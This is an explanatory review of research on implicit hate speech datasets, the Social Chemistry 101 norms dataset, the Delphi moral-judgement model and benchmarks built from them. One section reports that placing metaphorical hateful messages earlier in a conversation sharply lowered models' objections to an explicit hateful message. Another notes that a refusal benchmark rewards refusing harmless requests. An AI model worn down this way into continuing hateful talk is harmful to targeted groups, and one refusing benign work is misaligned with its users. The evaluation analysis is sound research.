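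Ocampo and colleagues count a post as explicit if the dictionary meaning of its words is hateful, even if it contains no slur. When they applied this definition to build their own dataset, they classified as explicit 317 of 617 posts that *Latent Hatred* labels as implicit (51%) and 183 of 353 hostile statements from ToxiGen (52%). In a trial on 100 posts from each of their sources, their annotators had agreed well on what was explicit (kappa 0.79), so the difference from *Latent Hatred*'s labels probably comes from the definitions.

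Social Bias Frames doesn't label posts as implicit or explicit. Sap and colleagues asked annotators whether a post was offensive, whether the writer meant to offend, which group it targeted, if any, and what it implied about that group. They also asked whether the writer seemed to belong to the group, which the other schemes ignore although it can change how offensive a remark is. Masud, Bajpai and Chakraborty (2023), in *Focal Inferential Infusion Coupled with Tractable Density Discrimination for Implicit Hate Detection*, point out that all the dataset's posts therefore count as implicit by default. That default is misleading, because Wiegand and colleagues found words from their list of abusive terms in 37.6% of the dataset's abusive posts.

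*Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises the categories in *Latent Hatred* for lacking a single criterion. It instead sorts posts by how they disguise hostility, using six "codetypes": irony, metaphor, pun, argot (a community's private vocabulary), abbreviation and idiom. Wei and colleagues started from lists of Chinese rhetorical devices and ways of forming internet slang, then removed any that had no English equivalent or were too similar to another, which left ten. Three annotators applied these to 200 posts from Chinese forums, with only moderate agreement (kappa 0.43), and the six most frequent became the codetypes.

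This scheme covers tricks that the other schemes don't list separately, such as replacing an insult with harmless Chinese characters that sound similar. It has no category for missing context or missing premises. Wei and colleagues warn that a codetype is not itself a sign of hate. One of their models, given descriptions of the codetypes, flagged a harmless comment containing the Chinese equivalent of "LOL". Adding the codetype definitions to each post had mixed effects on *Latent Hatred*. With one way of combining them, F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.70 for a version of Meta's Llama 2 but fell from 0.58 to 0.45 for the Chinese model Baichuan 2.

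Wang and colleagues come closest to sorting comments by what information is missing. They call a comment shallow if its intent is easy to see, targeted if it contains clues to a particular person, place or event, and context-dependent if its meaning is unclear without background. They sort harmless comments in the same way, so you can't tell from the category whether a comment is hateful. Three trained annotators reached kappas between 0.62 and 0.70 on four datasets.

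The boundaries still depend on what the reader already knows. Wang and colleagues class a remark that black people should go back to the cotton fields as shallow, because its racist meaning is widely known. They class a sneer about a "cotton picker" with practised movements as context-dependent. But both remarks allude to American slavery, and a reader who had never heard of it would need to learn the same history to understand either. The scheme also has no separate category for arguments. "Just look at the neighborhood's crime rate since they moved in" counts as targeted because the reader has to identify "they", but the reader also has to infer the claim that the newcomers caused the crime.

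### Slights, insults and mere mentions

Implicit hate can closely resemble harmless text. Masud and colleagues compared BERT's numerical representations of tweets from *Latent Hatred* and found that harmless tweets were, on average, closer to implicitly hateful tweets than to explicitly hateful ones, but only by about 2%. A model therefore needs to tell implicit hate from several similar kinds of speech.

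A microaggression is an everyday remark that slights members of a group, often without intent. In an example from Social Bias Frames, someone complains that they can't pronounce Korean artists' names. Annotators judged the remark offensive but not intended to offend, and took it to imply that Korean people have weird names. Whether this is hate speech depends on whether the definition requires an attack or only a demeaning implication. Hartvigsen and colleagues count microaggressions as what they call implicit toxicity. Social Bias Frames takes 2,011 of its 44,671 posts from a collection of possible microaggressions.

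Annotators seem to have rarely separated offence from intent. In Social Bias Frames, they marked posts as offensive 44.8% of the time and as intended to offend 43.4% of the time. Few posts can therefore have been offensive by accident, although many of the sources were forums for deliberately cruel jokes, where accidents are rare.

Offensive language isn't always hateful. Calling a former colleague a moron is an insult, but it doesn't attack the colleague for a protected characteristic. A polite sentence can also express a stereotype. Wiegand and colleagues give the example of saying that Jews "are good at making money", which sounds like praise.

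Negative sentences that mention a group cause a different problem, because only some of them demean the group. Wiegand and colleagues contrast "Muslims contaminate our planet" with "Muslims despise terrorism". Both combine the group's name with a negative verb, but only the first demeans Muslims. A model that looks for a group's name together with negative words would treat the two alike.

People also repeat hateful claims to report or oppose them. Wiegand and colleagues sampled 50 tweets containing the words "homosexuality is unnatural" and found that in 76% of them the writer was reporting the claim and clearly opposed it. A model that flagged every such tweet would mostly be flagging opponents of the claim. To avoid this, the model has to work out who holds the view, and none of the five kinds of missing information covers that.

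### A headline and a policy argument

The constructed headline "Three Muslims convicted of fraud" may be true, and it makes no general claim about Muslims. It is harmless by two distinctions that Wiegand and colleagues draw. They suggest that stereotypes tend to describe what a group habitually does, whereas this headline describes one event. They also distinguish accusing an individual, which may be a mere accusation, from presenting a whole group as criminals, which is abusive. However, ElSherief and colleagues counted a similar headline as hateful because of how it framed the people involved, and their classifier missed it.

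If there is hostility, it comes from the decision to mention religion. Readers expect a headline to include what is relevant. If the fraud had nothing to do with religion, they may look for another reason why the writer mentioned it, and the stereotype that Muslims are criminals provides one. But if the three had sold fake pilgrimages to other Muslims, their religion would be part of the story and readers would not need the stereotype to explain the headline. It would also help to know whether the same outlet ever writes "Three Christians convicted of fraud". A benchmark that shows only the headline leaves out both the article and the outlet's other headlines, so "it depends" may be the best answer.

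Arguments about immigration raise a different difficulty, because a statement about policy can also be hateful. Ocampo and colleagues follow Meta's rules, which exclude criticism of immigration policy from hate speech. Under this exception, "The town should take no more newcomers until it has built more homes" is not hateful. *Latent Hatred*, by contrast, includes a demand to end all non-white immigration. That demand is also about policy, but it selects people by race.

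Another constructed example is "Every family deserves to feel safe. Since the newcomers arrived, parents here no longer let their children play outside." It contains no insult or demand, and hardly anyone would reject the first sentence. To see why the writer put the two sentences together, a reader has to assume that the newcomers endanger children. The unstated conclusion is that the town should keep them out. The reader also needs to know who the newcomers are, because the passage is soft hate speech if they are an ethnic or religious group but a complaint about traffic if they are wealthy commuters who drive too fast.

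To distinguish the two arguments, a reader can ask whether each would still work if the newcomers were different people. The argument about homes would, since anyone who moves in needs somewhere to live. The argument about safety needs a premise about these newcomers in particular. This test isn't decisive, because someone who cites accurate crime figures for one group also relies on a premise about that group, and people disagree about when such an argument becomes an attack. But it shows that a model would have to reconstruct the argument and judge the missing premise, and that looking up individual words would not help.

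### How models handled metaphor

Zeng and colleagues tested how much detection depends on the form of the hostility. They gave models a safety rule and 150 texts each of explicit, implicit and metaphorical hate, and asked whether each text broke the rule. Every model caught more than 71% of the explicit texts, but the best model on metaphorical texts, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, caught only 54.6% of them.

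These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. The test also has two weaknesses that would matter for any model. First, all the texts were hateful, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and the results don't show whether a model that catches more metaphors would also flag innocent talk about gardens. Second, the annotators who approved the metaphors saw each one next to a plain statement of the hateful idea, which the models were not given. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many of the metaphors people would recognise without that help.

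In another experiment, the models took part in conversations containing an explicitly hateful message. When this message came alone, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to continue or gave a warning in 95% of cases. That rate fell to 43% when a neutral opening and three metaphorical messages came before it. The rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 78%, and for Meta's Llama 3 70B from 90% to 32%.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the metaphors. They found that GPT-4o objected in 89% of conversations when the explicit message directly followed the neutral opening. But they didn't try putting three harmless messages before it, so the length of the conversation may account for part of the effect. The experiment also measured only whether a model objected, and a model can recognise hostility without remarking on it.

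### One ability or several

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that detecting implicit hate takes more than one ability, because which kinds of posts were hard depended on the method. They built a separate method for each of their three categories and then tried each method on the other two. The plain method used a small BERT model that saw only the comment. Another gave a BERT model the comment and GPT-4's explanation of the comment's references. The third had GPT-4 infer the missing context using written rules that it had refined on training examples. The table shows their accuracy on Social Bias Frames.

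| Method | Shallow | Targeted | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 81.6% | 66.6% | 66.2% |
| Comment with explanation | 75.2% | 84.5% | 71.3% |
| Inferred context | 88.8% | 81.6% | 80.9% |

The plain method did better on shallow comments than on targeted ones, while the method with explanations did better on targeted ones. This pattern held on all four datasets, two in English and two in Chinese, and is hard to explain if the comments differ only in difficulty. Explanations seem to help when a comment refers to something unstated and to get in the way when its meaning is already clear.

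Each method may do well on its own category partly because the researchers developed it for that category. Accuracy also depends on the share of hateful comments in each category, and the program that sorted the comments was right only 81% of the time on this dataset. The method that used GPT-4 for the final judgement did well in all three columns, so a stronger model seems to help with every kind of comment.

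Detecting implicit hate seems to require several abilities, followed by a shared last step. Decoding an abbreviation, recognising an allusion, interpreting a metaphor and completing an argument are different tasks, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Once the model has worked out the full meaning, it has to judge whether it demeans a group, and this judgement is much the same in every case.

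A single score averages over these abilities, and the weight of each depends on how the researchers collected their posts. Wiegand and colleagues examined samples of abusive posts that contained no listed abusive words. Jokes made up 41% of the sample from Social Bias Frames but at most 2.5% of each sample from the four other datasets. A model that catches 90% of jokes and 50% of other abusive posts would catch about 66% of a sample like the one from Social Bias Frames, but only 50% of a sample without jokes.

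Wiegand and colleagues therefore recommend a separate dataset for each subtype, with harmless examples for contrast. A metaphor dataset, for example, would include harmless metaphors about the same groups. Splitting existing test sets by subtype is a poor substitute because they contain too few examples of the rarer subtypes. Ocampo and colleagues' test set has 186 implicitly hateful posts, and about 14 of them would contain a metaphor if the proportion is the same as in the whole dataset. One more correct answer would then raise a model's score on metaphors by about 7 percentage points.

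## Social Chemistry 101: norms written as rules of thumb

Readers sometimes need to know a social norm before they can see why a post is hostile. In Social Chemistry 101, Forbes and colleagues tried to write such norms down. They showed crowd workers one-line descriptions of everyday situations and asked which social rules came to mind.

### One situation, several rules

A rule of thumb has two parts, an action and a judgement of it. In "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", the action is running a blender at 5am and the judgement is that this is rude. Workers wrote between one and five rules for each situation. To show why one is often not enough, Forbes and colleagues give the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me" and four rules:

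- It is unacceptable to injure a person.
- People should not steal from others.
- It is bad to betray a friend.
- It is OK to want to take revenge.

The rules about injury and revenge apply to the narrator, and the rules about stealing and betrayal apply to the friend. The situation doesn't mention betrayal, but a reader infers it from knowing that people expect more loyalty from friends than from strangers, which makes stealing from a friend worse than ordinary theft.

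Forbes and colleagues describe such rules as possibly conflicting, and these four do pull a reader's sympathy in different directions. But they don't contradict one another, since it can be OK to want revenge and still wrong to take it. Somebody could accept all four and remain unsure whether the punch was justified, because the dataset lists the considerations without ranking them.

### The attributes

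Annotators then separated each rule into its judgement and its action, and labelled both the rule and the action. Forbes and colleagues count 12 attributes but describe only the 11 in the table. The twelfth is presumably the action itself, which annotators wrote in their own words. The last two columns show made-up labels for two of the rules about the punch.

| Attribute | Choices | "Unacceptable to injure a person" | "OK to want to take revenge" |
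|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels on the rule** | | | |
| Category | Morality, social norm, advice, "it is what it is" | Morality | Social norm |
| Moral foundations | Any of care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity | Care | Fairness |
| Anticipated agreement | Five bands, from almost no one to over 90% | Over 90% | About 50% |
| Who should heed it | A person in the situation | Narrator | Narrator |
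| **Labels on the action** | | | |
| Social judgement | Five steps, from very bad to very good | Very bad | Expected or OK |
| Anticipated agreement with that judgement | The same five bands | Over 90% | About 50% |
| Cultural pressure | Five steps, from strong pressure against to strong pressure for | Strong pressure against | Pressure against |
| Legality | Legal, tolerated, illegal | Illegal | Legal |
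| Agency | Something people do, or something that happens to them | Do | Happens to them |
| Who would do it | A person in the situation | Narrator | Narrator |
| Whether that person does it | Five steps, from explicitly not to explicitly | Explicitly | Probably |

The labels in one row reflect different points of view. For the social judgement, annotators had to record what the writer of the rule meant, even if they disagreed. They could mark a rule as controversial only under anticipated agreement, where they estimated how many people would accept it. For cultural pressure, they reported what they or people they knew felt, and for legality, they used the law where they lived.

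People's judgement of an action doesn't always match the pressure they feel about it. The instructions use wearing clothes as an example of both behaviour that is merely expected and behaviour under strong cultural pressure. People aren't praised for getting dressed, but they are criticised if they don't. When Forbes and colleagues plotted the data, they also found the reverse, actions that people consider good or bad but feel free to do or not do.

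### Collecting situations and rules

The 104,000 situations came from four sources. Two are the Reddit forums r/confessions (32,000) and r/amitheasshole (30,000), where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Another 30,000 are sentences from ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 are headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby.

Forbes and colleagues took only the titles of posts from Reddit, leaving out the explanations underneath and the verdicts of other users. One of the resulting situations is "banning my ex from my Spotify account". Whether that is petty or reasonable may depend on who pays for the account and whether the ex had agreed to stop using it, but the workers had to write their rules without these details.

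Workers wrote the rules as if explaining the basics of good and bad behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense to somebody who hadn't seen the situation, and several rules for one situation had to express different ideas. Rules also had to be at the right level of generality. In the instructions' example, where someone didn't tip a cashier last Tuesday, a rule about last Tuesday is too specific and "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague. An acceptable rule is that it is usually OK not to tip cashiers in shops.

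The result was 292,000 rules, about 260,000 of them unique, with an average length of ten words. Forbes and colleagues collected 365,000 sets of labels for these rules. Because some rules received several sets, most have only one. The estimate that 75–90% of people would agree with a rule is therefore usually one person's guess. All of this work came from 137 people, whose backgrounds are covered in the section on whose judgement supplies the correct answer.

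Forbes and colleagues limit the dataset to the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America. They expect people in many cultures to agree about punching someone, but not about kissing someone on the cheek as a greeting.

### How a model predicts a rule

Forbes and colleagues trained several language models to produce rules and labels for new situations. Let *s* be the situation, *r* a rule, *a* the action in the rule, *b_r* the labels on the rule and *b_a* the labels on the action. The probability of all the annotations for a situation is then a product of two terms:

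p(r, a, b_r, b_a | s) = p(r, b_r | s) × p(a, b_a | r, b_r, s)

The first term is the probability that the situation evokes this rule with these labels. The second is the probability of the action and its labels given the rule. Predicting the second is too easy to be an interesting test because the rule already contains the action. For example, "injuring a person" can be taken almost directly from "It is unacceptable to injure a person". Forbes and colleagues therefore trained separate models to predict the action from the situation alone, p(a, b_a | s).

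The term for the rule can be divided again:

p(r, b_r | s) = p(b_r | s) × p(r | s, b_r)

Forbes and colleagues tested free generation, where the model first picks labels that suit the situation and then writes a rule that fits them. They also tested controlled generation, where they supplied the labels and the model wrote only the rule, p(r | s, b_r). For the punch, they might ask for a rule about fairness that half of people would accept, and "It is OK to want to take revenge" would be a good answer.

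Controlled generation involves one fewer step but is harder, because the model can't choose labels that are easy to satisfy. To avoid impossible requests, the researchers used only combinations of labels that annotators had given for the same situation.

### The 2020 results

The models were versions of GPT, GPT-2, BART and T5, all now obsolete. Forbes and colleagues kept 10% of the situations for testing. Human judges rated how relevant each rule was to its situation on a scale from 1 to 3. A rule picked at random from the dataset scored 1.25, and a rule copied from the most similar training situation scored 2.00. In free generation, T5 scored highest at 2.78, followed by BART at 2.60 and the largest GPT-2 model at 2.53.

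Most of this ability came from what the models had learned before they saw any rules. When Forbes and colleagues trained the same large GPT-2 model on Social Chemistry 101 without first training it on general text, its relevance score was 1.37, barely better than random. The dataset seems to have taught the pre-trained models how to express norms as rules more than the norms themselves.

The models were worse at following labels. Judges labelled the generated rules and actions, and the researchers compared these labels with the intended ones using micro-F1, which pools all the individual decisions before calculating F1. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

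| Attribute | Random rule, its own labels | Random rule, supplied labels | GPT-2, supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Moral foundations | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Agreement with the rule | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Agency | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Social judgement | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Agreement with the judgement | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Cultural pressure | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
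| Legality | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Whether the person does it | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

A random rule scores 0.90 for agency and 0.84 for moral foundations in the first column of figures. There, the rule comes with the labels an annotator gave it, and the judges label the same rule, so they tend to agree with the annotator whether or not the rule has anything to do with the situation. Only the last attribute depends on the situation, and the random rule fails almost completely on it.

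In the second column the labels come from the test situation, so the random rule can match them only by chance. It still scores 0.84 for agency and 0.74 for legality, presumably because most rules concern legal things that people choose to do. If 91% of the actions were things people do and 9% were things that happen to them, two actions picked at random would match 0.91² + 0.09² = 84% of the time. GPT-2's score of 0.74 for legality is no evidence of control, because the random rule scores the same. Its scores for social judgement and cultural pressure are better evidence, because they are about twice the random rule's.

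The first column also roughly shows how well people agree. For social judgement it is only 0.57, so GPT-2's 0.51 is close to what an annotator would achieve. Forbes and colleagues conclude that the models still had difficulty following a full set of labels, and for some attributes part of that difficulty comes from the labels themselves.

Forbes and colleagues also ran GPT-2 on 50,000 political headlines from 2018. The rules it generated involved care and fairness slightly more often for headlines from left-leaning sources, and loyalty and sanctity slightly more often for those from right-leaning sources. They say this strongly corroborates earlier psychological research. The directions match, but the correlations are tiny. For fairness, the correlation is 0.05, so a source's politics accounts for about 0.25% of the variation. With 50,000 headlines, even a relationship this weak is statistically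 significant.

### Describing norms and prescribing them

A descriptive claim about morality reports what people think, for example "Most Americans think it is rude to run a blender at 5am." A prescriptive claim states how people ought to behave, for example "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." Forbes and colleagues call their rules descriptive and say that they are not prescribing what is right or wrong. (They also use the two words in a sociological sense, in which legality stands for prescriptive norms and cultural pressure for descriptive ones.)

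A rule of thumb read on its own, however, is a prescriptive claim. It is worded the way people explain good behaviour to a five-year-old, usually without adding that opinions differ. The dataset is descriptive because of the information around the rule, namely that one worker wrote it and another guessed how many people would agree. Even then, the data show only what annotators say people think, because nobody polled the public.

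Researchers can easily maintain this distinction while studying the dataset, but it becomes harder to maintain once someone trains a system on the rules and lets people ask it questions.

### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), where several of the Social Chemistry researchers worked, released Delphi, a language model that gives a moral judgement on any action a user types in. *Delphi* (2021), the paper that introduced it, starts from the problem that general rules can fail in particular cases, as when helping a friend, which is usually good, means helping them spread fake news. AI2 (2021) told its newsletter readers that Delphi could suggest moral judgements about any situation and had received millions of inputs within weeks.

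Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgements, of which about 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry 101, as they report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the later journal version. That is five times the number of rules in the dataset, because the researchers reworded the rules, turned some into questions and combined actions with their situations. They also reversed judgements. From the rule that it is kind to protect the feelings of others, they made one item with the answer "yes, it is kind" and another stating that protecting people's feelings is rude, with the answer "no, it is kind".

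For questions about an action, the fields listed as coming from Social Chemistry 101 are the action, the situation, the social judgement and its wording, but not anticipated agreement. A rule that an annotator marked controversial could therefore produce the same unqualified answer as one that nearly everybody accepts. Conflicting rules about a situation also became separate training items, although a user who asks about punching a friend who stole something gets a single answer.

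Delphi often adjusts its answer sensibly when the details change. Killing a bear is "wrong", killing a bear to save a child is "okay", and killing a bear to please a child is "wrong". On test items from the same collection, its answers matched the crowd workers' labels 92.8% of the time. GPT-4 reached 79.5% without any examples. But GPT-3, an older model, rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples, so unfamiliarity with the format and the annotators' conventions may explain much of the gap. Delphi reached 86.9% when trained on only 0.1% of its training data, fewer than 2,000 items. As with Social Chemistry's own models, most of the relevant knowledge seems to have come from earlier training.

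GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* described the original version's 92.1% accuracy as agreement with "human ethical norms". This is a much larger claim than saying it agreed with the labels of a particular group of crowd workers.

The public soon found worse answers. *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, by the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan for Carnegie Council, reports that Delphi's first version called it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. The word "violently" often signals wrongdoing, and here it seems to have outweighed the harmless context. Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called $15 billion wasteful. Other users got racist and sexist answers. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon users had to tick three boxes before they could ask a question.

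### Can a system that answers moral questions be descriptive?

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues argue that better answers would not solve the problem, and call such systems "unsafe at any accuracy". They mainly object to the claim that Delphi is descriptive. A moral judgement ranks actions as better or worse, so in their view a system that generates one is prescribing, whatever its developers intend. They accept that a collection of judgements could help researchers describe a population's views, if it held up against established methods such as surveys. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the first version of their critique, already called Delphi an inconsistent model of normative, or prescriptive, ethics.

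The charge of inconsistency concerns disagreement among the annotators. A researcher describing public opinion wants to record disagreement as part of the description. A system that has to give one answer can't use it in the same way, because two conflicting judgements can't both be its answer.

Talat and colleagues also object to treating the most common opinion as the correct one. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average tends to be close because the ox has a weight and individual errors cancel out. Answers to moral questions can't be checked by measurement, and a crowd can share a prejudice. Discrimination against Roma people has majority support in parts of Europe, and slavery once had wide support. Moral views have changed through argument, which requires people who dissent and can be held responsible for what they say. Nobody is responsible for Delphi's answers in this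 way, since the crowd workers don't know how the system recombines their judgements.

Some of the judgements aren't moral ones. Delphi said that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is bad, which is medical advice. Jiang and colleagues defend including a wide range of norms by arguing that psychologists have found no coherent boundary between morality and convention. This defence doesn't cover health advice. Social Chemistry 101 also has a category label that separates advice from morality, and Forbes and colleagues had suggested that later users might use it to filter the rules.

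Delphi's developers replied to the main objection in 2022 by comparing their system to the World Values Survey, which has collected people's moral views in many countries since 1981. The survey records which opinions are common, and nobody accuses its staff of endorsing them. The developers argued that readers can interpret Delphi's output the same way, and that going from "most people think this" to "this is right" would take a further argument, which they don't make. They also warned users not to rely on Delphi for moral advice.

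The comparison is only partly convincing. A survey reports the percentage of respondents in a particular country who gave each answer. Delphi says "It's wrong" without giving a population or a percentage, so a user has to remember the disclaimer to read this as a report. Allen and Karlan worry that ordinary users, who aren't trying to trick the system, will treat it as an authority. A system that answered "About 80% of American crowd workers would probably call this rude" would avoid most of this problem. Social Chemistry 101 has a label for the share of people who agree, although the figures are guesses. So Talat and colleagues' objection is strong against Delphi as built but weaker against the idea of predicting moral opinions.

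The developers have a better answer to the charge of inconsistency. Moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together with general principles, a method known as reflective equilibrium. Conflicting inputs can therefore still lead to a consistent result. But the revision is difficult, and the developers acknowledge that Delphi doesn't do it in the way this method requires. In one of their own examples, Delphi labels practising the drums "okay" at 12:15pm and "rude" at 12:30pm.

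### Correcting the crowd

In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues concede more to the critics, accepting that a system trained only on crowd workers' opinions will copy the workers' shared prejudices. They build their case on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that moral theorists could look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later held that theory must "work from both ends", with principles of justice correcting the judgements.

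To measure this, they combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%.

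The change in wording matters because the original sentence is ambiguous. Someone may deny that homeless people "have" a right because they know that governments often ignore it. More importantly, the test applies a prescriptive standard to a system meant to be descriptive. If Delphi correctly predicted that most crowd workers would deny a right to some group, it would fail the test even though it did what it was trained to do.

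Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they had crowd workers correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from users of the demo, many about race, gender and other identities, and retrained the model on the results. This roughly halved the errors on the original wording, to 0.7%. They also combined Delphi with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", in a system that searches for the judgement that best fits both the rules and Delphi's answers. The combined system was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi alone on morally extreme questions from the demo, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary test items. Both remedies depend on the researchers' decisions about which opinions need correcting.

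Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to steer a story generator. The generator proposed several continuations, and they used Delphi's scores to pick the most morally positive one. This use is prescriptive even if the training data are descriptive, because Delphi's judgements determine what another system writes. The researchers still say that Delphi "is not ready" to guide people's everyday ethical decisions, and leave open whether a successor should.

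One of their experiments tested Delphi on implicit hate speech. They fine-tuned it on 100 posts from *Latent Hatred* and compared it with T5 and with UNICORN, the common-sense question-answering model from which they had built Delphi. Delphi did 5.8% better than the stronger of the two, which suggests that training on social norms helps a model recognise hostility.

The improvement could also come from the 28,000 items in Delphi's training data taken from Social Bias Frames, which train a model to recognise offensive posts. ElSherief and colleagues had also added posts from Social Bias Frames to *Latent Hatred*, so Delphi may already have been trained on some of the same posts. Testing a version of Delphi trained only on Social Chemistry 101 would give a clearer answer, because any improvement would then have to come from the rules of thumb.

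## How norm data are turned into tests for language models

Forbes and colleagues built Social Chemistry 101 to train models that write rules of thumb. Other researchers have since used it to test models, which requires a single correct answer to each question. To get one, they keep only part of each entry, and what the test measures depends on which part they keep.

### From rule of thumb to exam question

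Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *TRUSTGPT*, took the action and the judgement from each rule and reduced the judgements' many wordings to three: "it's okay", "it's good" and "it's wrong". In one of their tasks, the model sees only the action and picks one of the three. They measured both hard accuracy, which counts exact matches with the dataset, and soft accuracy, which also accepts "it's okay" when the dataset calls an action good or wrong. They allowed this because people can reasonably differ about cases such as being mad at one's family for being inappropriate.

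A model that answers "it's okay" to every question would have a soft accuracy of 100%. If 40 of 100 actions were good, 40 wrong and 20 okay, its hard accuracy would be 20%. Soft accuracy is lenient even on questions where almost everyone agrees, so a model would get credit for saying that it's okay to injure a person. The metric doesn't use the dataset's labels for anticipated agreement, which could have limited the leniency to disputed cases.

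The other task tests whether a model refuses an instruction that conflicts with a norm. The instruction tells the model to say something toxic when doing a good action, or something benign when doing a bad one. The score is the share of instructions the model refuses. Huang, Yu and colleagues detected refusals from stock phrases like "As an AI language model".

Refusing makes sense for the toxic half of this task but much less for the benign half. If a model is told to say something benign when running a blender at 5am, it might write "Sorry about the noise, I have an early shift." The test counts this answer as a failure, even though a considerate neighbour would say the same thing. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The eight models in the study, which included ChatGPT and Meta's first LLaMA, are long obsolete, but the scoring problems would affect any model.

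TrustGen, a benchmark from 2025, adds a step in which a language model rewrites each item as a short scenario. The model being tested then rates the scenario as good, neutral or bad.

The table applies these methods to "It is bad to betray a friend", one of the rules for the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me". This rule applies to the friend. The wording of the test items is made up.

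| Method | What the model gets | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| TrustGPT, choosing a judgement | The behaviour "betraying a friend" | It's wrong |
| TrustGPT, refusing | An instruction to say something benign when betraying a friend | Any refusal |
| TrustGen | "Sam found out that Lee, an old friend, had been stealing from him, and punched Lee." | Bad |

The TrustGPT versions omit the theft and the punch, so answering no longer requires weighing loyalty against violence. The remaining question is easy because the word "betraying" already expresses disapproval. The answer would also be the same whether the annotator had expected nearly everyone to agree with the rule or only half.

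The scenario restores the details but no longer makes clear whose behaviour the model should judge. A model that answers "bad" because of Sam's punch is marked correct, although the rule is about Lee. If the item had come from another rule for the same situation, "It is OK to want to take revenge", the correct answer to the same scenario would be "neutral", and the model's answer would be marked wrong.

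### Verdicts on a narrator

A test can avoid this confusion by asking about one person. In *SOCIALGAZE*, Vijjini, Menon and colleagues (2024) had models decide whether the narrator was at fault in 1,500 posts from r/amitheasshole, one of the Reddit forums used to build Social Chemistry 101. They used the full posts, which averaged 432 words, instead of only the titles.

This format restores the circumstances and the person being judged, but it leaves out controversial cases because the researchers kept only posts where more than 70% of the forum's verdicts agreed. They also merged "everyone is at fault" with "the narrator is at fault", and "no one is at fault" with "the narrator is not at fault". The forum judged the narrator not at fault in 84% of the remaining posts.

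OpenAI's GPT-3.5 blamed the narrator in 51% of cases, while the community did so in 16%. In one post, it called a woman selfish for refusing to help a man in a wheelchair, although she was vomiting blood and looking after her children at the time. When Vijjini and colleagues had the model summarise each post and list both sides' actions before giving a verdict, it blamed the narrator in 24% of cases, and its macro F1 rose from 51.8 to 63.0.

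The researchers present this as better alignment with human judgement, but macro recall barely changed, from 64.9 to 65.8. Macro recall averages the share of blameworthy narrators that the model blamed and the share of blameless ones that it cleared. The extra steps seem to have made GPT-3.5 more lenient, which suits a dataset where most narrators are blameless, without making it much better at telling the two groups apart.

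### Three benchmarks compared

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, compared models' results on Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories and ETHICS. For Social Chemistry 101, the models rated a situation on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. Each item in Moral Stories (Emelin and colleagues, 2021) contains a norm, a situation, a person's intention and two possible actions, one of which follows the norm. The model has to pick the more moral action. In ETHICS, by Hendrycks and colleagues, the model judges whether everyday conduct is acceptable (one item reads "I flushed the cat down the toilet"), whether an excuse is reasonable, or whether a character trait fits a description, depending on the item.

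In a pilot study, the researchers gave 100 items from each dataset to six OpenAI models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, the mini versions of both, o3-mini and o4-mini. The main study used 400 items per dataset and three models. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Chance | Pilot, six models | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | 50 | 100 | 98.8 | 74.8 | 49.9 |
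| ETHICS | 50 | 67–84 | 67.4 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| Social Chemistry 101 | 20 | about 31 | 51.9 | 56.8 | 50.2 |

The perfect scores on Moral Stories show little about moral judgement. Each item states the norm, so a model only has to identify which action breaks it. Huang, Kwak and An acknowledge that the way the items are built reveals the answer. They also describe the first action as moral and the second as immoral. Unless they shuffled the order, a model that always chose the first action would also score 100%.

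The ETHICS scores depend heavily on which items the researchers chose. The pilot used only judgements of everyday conduct, and the main study used none of these. The right answer was "does not apply" for 88.3% of the items about character traits, so always giving that answer would have scored 88.3%. The three models scored between 24% and 40%. All three answered too often that a trait applied, perhaps because they understand trait words more loosely than the people who wrote the items.

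Huang, Kwak and An interpret the 31% pilot score on Social Chemistry 101 as evidence that models struggle with nuanced social expectations. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's rise from about 30% in the pilot to 52% in their main study. The difference is too large to be a sampling accident, and GPT-5 can't have learned the norms in between. One change was that the prompt now required exactly four steps of reasoning. The low pilot score must therefore have come at least partly from how the researchers asked the questions, scored the answers or picked the items.

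The answer format could explain many of the errors. The printed prompt tells the model to finish the sentence "The action is morally ..." and doesn't mention a scale. The answer "wrong" could correspond to either "bad" or "very bad", so the scorer has to guess. If the five labels were equally common and a model always got the direction right, a scorer who read every "wrong" as "bad" and every "right" as "good" would still mark the model correct only 60% of the time.

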